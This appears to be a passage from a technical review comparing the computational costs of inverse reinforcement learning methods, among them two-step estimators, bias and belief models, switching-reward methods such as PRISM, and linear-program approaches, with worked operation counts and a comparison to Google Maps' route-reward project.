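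Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator of 1993 is more flexible. It first estimates the demonstrator's policy from the data, then calculates how much of each feature someone following that policy would accumulate. Suppose a cyclist who takes a certain street will go on to cover a discounted distance of 12 and a discounted climb of 3. With weights of −1 for distance and −2 for climbing, the features contribute −18 to the value of that street. If the observer changes the climbing weight to −3, the contribution can be updated to −21 without planning a new route. Rawat and Rust count one linear system to solve per feature, plus one for the random shocks. Ten features therefore require 11 systems, whereas policy iteration would require about 1,000 for 200 candidate rewards at five rounds each. However, errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward.

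Single-loop methods update the reward and the values together instead of finishing one calculation before starting the other. Guided cost learning, for example, improves the policy for only a few iterations before changing the reward again. Rawat and Rust report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray removes the inner loop and makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

Claims of large speed-ups deserve some caution, because they can depend on how the standard method is run. In 2012, Su and Judd claimed that a method with the Bellman equations as constraints was much faster than the nested method, but they had used slow value iteration in the nested method's inner loop. When other researchers used the equivalent of policy iteration instead, the two methods took roughly the same time, and the nested method was faster on test problems with large samples.

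Model-free methods don't need the transition probabilities. They learn from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, so they don't have to sum over every possible next state. But relying on the one outcome recorded in each step can inflate the squared error. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, the correct average is 5, but either outcome differs from it by 5, so even a perfect estimate appears to have a squared error of 25. One remedy is to train a second neural network to predict the average, which makes the optimisation harder.

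These shortcuts were designed for demonstrators who understand their situation. Recorded steps don't show what the demonstrator expected, so a model-free method can't by itself represent a driver who misjudges the ice. The two-step estimator also assumes that demonstrators correctly foresee their own behaviour. The naive walker expects to walk past the donut shop but then goes in, so her observed policy gives the wrong value for what she thought the short road was worth. Methods that relax the standard assumptions therefore often have to return to explicit planning.

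### Biases and false beliefs

An unknown β in the Boltzmann model is the relaxation that requires the least computation. The action values don't depend on β, so they only have to be computed once. The budget model of Jacob and colleagues requires nearly as little, since a single planning run covers every budget.

Most other biases change the plan itself. An observer who considers ten strengths of hyperbolic discounting, each in a naive and a sophisticated version, plus a demonstrator without the bias, must run 21 planners for each candidate reward. A run with hyperbolic discounting also takes more computation than a standard one, because the planner must compute a separate value for every delay. The number of planners stays the same as the environment grows, and they can run in parallel.

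Modelling uncertain beliefs takes more computation because the beliefs become part of the state. Suppose a town has 100 junctions and a person isn't sure whether a shop is open. If the observer rounds that person's confidence to one of 11 levels, from 0% to 100%, there are 1,100 combinations of place and belief. With three such shops there are 133,100, and a sweep that treats every combination as a possible next state takes about 1.8 million times as much computation as it did with no shops. A fixed but wrong idea of how the world works, as in the study by Reddy and colleagues, doesn't enlarge the state, but the observer then has to estimate the transition probabilities the person believes in.

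Forgetting is worse still, because the observer has to consider every way in which the person's memory could have decayed. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu and colleagues put the cost of exact inference after t steps at the order of |S|ᵗ t!. With 20 states and 10 steps, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹. Their nested particle filter needs on the order of

(number of forgetting rates) × (number of memory guesses per rate) × t × |S|

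operations. With 11 rates and 100 guesses for each, the same example costs 220,000.

The factor t is there because a person who forgets a sighting has to reconsider everything they concluded from it. The filter therefore reprocesses the whole remembered history at every step, while an ordinary filter only updates its latest belief. Over 100 steps, this means processing 5,050 remembered steps instead of 100.

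Zhu and colleagues conclude that the filter is fast enough for real-time use. They base this on the operation count rather than a measured running time, and the count leaves out most of the planning. Before running the filter, they had to train 11 policies by reinforcement learning, one for each forgetting rate. They chose this type of filter partly because some alternatives would propose new rates during inference and need a new policy for each. If the observer also had to consider 200 candidate rewards, it would need 2,200 policies.

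The attention model of Banerjee and colleagues has a different bottleneck, the number of subsets of objects on the road that a driver might notice. Each subset leads to a different plan, and ten objects have 1,024 subsets while twenty have more than a million. But the driver's biases affect only how likely each subset is, not the best plan for it. An observer who knows the reward can therefore solve for all the subsets once and then test each possible bias with almost no extra computation. This made it practical to fit 1,000 simulated drivers on the small grid.

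For the realistic traffic scenes, Banerjee and colleagues replaced the separate plans with one pre-trained driving network and left unnoticed vehicles out of its input. The input could include only one other vehicle at a time, so ten vehicles gave ten cases to consider instead of 1,024. This limit greatly reduces computation, but it rules out drivers who watch two cars at once.

### Rewards that drift or switch

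A drifting reward takes a lot of computation because it can change at every time step. According to Sheng and colleagues, dynamic IRL needs a separate Bellman solve for each one. That means 20 solves for the short trips that Ashwood and colleagues took from the mouse recordings, and 500 for the longer trajectories in later studies. A switching model with three intentions needs only three reward calculations per round, regardless of the recording's length.

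Switching models also have to work out which intention was active at each step. HIQL evaluates every possible switch from one intention to another, so it needs on the order of nK² operations for n steps and K intentions. PRISM, the recurrent-network method of Sheng and colleagues, treats the steps separately once the network has processed the trajectory, so it needs on the order of nK. With three intentions, this reduces the computation by a factor of three.

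The nK figure doesn't include the work of running the network, so it overstates the saving. With an input of 128 numbers and a memory of 128 numbers, the network needs about 33,000 multiplications per step, whereas K² is 9. PRISM therefore doesn't do less arithmetic than HIQL at this stage, although a graphics processor does these multiplications very quickly.

Sheng and colleagues measured how long each part of PRISM takes.

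| Part of one round | Labyrinth: 127 states, 3 intentions | Robot arm: 2,048 states, 4 intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which intention was active | 0.03 s | 4.10 s |
| Calculating the reward, per intention | 0.60 s | 1.53 s |
| Updating the network | 0.09 s | 2.90 s |
| Whole round | 1.92 s | 8.54 s |
| Number of rounds | about 140 | about 80 |
| Total time | about 5 minutes | about 12 minutes |

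In the labyrinth, the three reward calculations take 1.80 of the 1.92 seconds, so a faster way of assigning intentions would save little time. It could save more for the robot arm, where the assignment takes almost half of the round. The robot-arm figures aren't quite consistent. The total of 8.54 seconds has room for only one reward calculation of 1.53 seconds, while four in a row would bring the round to about 13 seconds and the whole run to 17 minutes. Perhaps the four ran at the same time, or the 1.53 seconds covers all of them.

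The two columns are also a poor guide to how PRISM scales, partly because Sheng and colleagues used a laptop graphics card for the labyrinth and a newer desktop one for the robot arm. If every state could follow every other, a sweep for the robot arm would take about 2,000 times as many multiplications as one for the labyrinth, yet the reward calculation took only two and a half times as long. At these sizes, fixed overheads or shortcuts in the software probably affect the running time more than the arithmetic does. The table shows that PRISM is practical on ordinary hardware, but Sheng and colleagues didn't time HIQL or SWIRL, so it doesn't show that PRISM is faster than either.

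### The cost of remembering earlier places

SWIRL adds recent places to the state. If the state covers L places, including the current one, the number of states grows from |S| to |S|^L. For the labyrinth with L = 2, that is 127² = 16,129 states. A sweep over all of them, with every state as a possible successor, takes about a billion multiplications instead of 64,516, roughly 16,000 times as many. An exact policy evaluation takes about 2 million times as much computation.

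Those figures assume that a mouse could jump from any place to any other. But it can reach only neighbouring places, so most of the 16,129 pairs never occur. If each of the four actions leads to a single place, each extra place remembered multiplies the number of possible sequences by at most four.

| Places in the state | All combinations | Most that a mouse could walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
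| 2 | 16,129 | 508 |
| 3 | about 2 million | 2,032 |
| 5 | about 33 billion | 32,512 |

The same fact reduces the computation in each sweep, because the program looks up only one next state for each action instead of averaging over all states. A sweep that uses both savings takes 508 operations without history and at most 2,032 with the previous place included, so the increase is at most fourfold rather than 16,000-fold. The number of operations still grows exponentially with the length of the history, so long histories remain impractical, but a window of a few places takes much less computation than the formula |S|ᴸ suggests.

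A reward machine with few internal states can need less computation than a history window. A machine with three internal states triples the number of states, to 381 for the labyrinth, and can record an event from any time in the past. Finding the right machine is difficult, because the search used by Topper and colleagues has to replan for each of the many machines it tries.

### One optimisation instead of many solves

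The suboptimality-bound method of Kim and colleagues relaxes an assumption without requiring more planning. It has no inner planning loop because a single linear program finds the reward and the values together. The program has |S||A| + |S| variables. For their 20-by-20 grid with five actions, that is 2,400 variables (2,000 rewards and 400 values). Each extra demonstrator adds just one constraint to the 2,000 from the Bellman equations.

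A linear program that only finds the optimal values for a known reward has 400 variables. The program that infers the reward is six times as large, but the observer solves it once instead of once per candidate reward.

Whether this saves time depends on the solver. A common type solves a system of equations at every step, and without shortcuts, a system six times as large takes 216 times as long to solve. A few dozen such steps could take longer than the standard method's whole search. But in this grid each action leads to one square, so each Bellman constraint involves only three of the 2,400 variables, which solvers can use to save a lot of time.

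Kim and colleagues also made one of the few fair comparisons of running time. In their language-model experiment, they trained the bounds method and maximum entropy on the same network, with the same amount of data, batch size and number of passes, and the two took nearly the same time. This is expected, since both methods spend most of their time running the network and do so in much the same way. The bounds method also saved some work by learning the advantage of each action directly, so it didn't need separate estimates of rewards and values.

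In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu and colleagues' method took an average of 9 milliseconds per segment for the snake that chases a moving reward, and 432 milliseconds for all 48 segments. The grid has 2,304 squares, but each segment's problem included only the squares that the snake visited in that segment. The snake made 2,022 moves, or about 42 per segment, so a typical problem had around 40 states. The same method took 1.65 seconds on a 16-by-16 grid when the problem included every square.

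The 432 milliseconds also don't include finding when the reward changed, which PRISM's 5 minutes for the labyrinth do, so these times don't show that the convex method is hundreds of times faster. Zhu and colleagues also fixed the weight on the preference for simple rewards beforehand, and choosing it automatically would require solving the problem several times. They say that other methods generally need minutes for a 16 by 16 grid, but they didn't run any to compare.

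Some methods for observing learners, including the copying strategy of Abdel Sadek and colleagues and the gradient method of Ramponi and colleagues, also avoid planning for each candidate reward.

### The distance from Google Maps

None of the relaxed methods has come near the scale of the Google Maps project, which applied the standard method with 360 million reward parameters and 110 million trips. PRISM's robot-arm model, one of the largest among them, has four reward tables of 65,536 entries each, or about 262,000 numbers in total, while Google's reward has roughly 1,400 times as many.

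Kim and colleagues used a network with 1.5 billion parameters, more than Google's model, but they started from an existing language model and trained only a small set of added weights, so comparing parameter counts is misleading. They used 10,000 demonstrations, five for each of 2,000 arithmetic tasks, while Google had about 11,000 times as many trips. The traffic experiment by Banerjee and colleagues used 17,200 simulated trajectories in ten scenes.

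Roads are also an unusually favourable setting. Rawat and Rust say a similar project with taxis in Shanghai succeeded partly because a driver who takes a street knows where it leads. Each junction leads directly to only a few others, so a sweep takes about as much computation as listing the streets.

Some relaxed methods could benefit from this too. If three streets lead into each junction, a reward that depends on the previous junction needs only three times as many states. Testing 21 kinds of planner would take about 21 times as much computation, which is a lot for a system of this size but still possible. False beliefs would be much harder to include. If a driver may be wrong about which of 20 streets are closed, the model must combine every junction with about a million possible sets of beliefs, so a city-wide model would have to ignore most of them.
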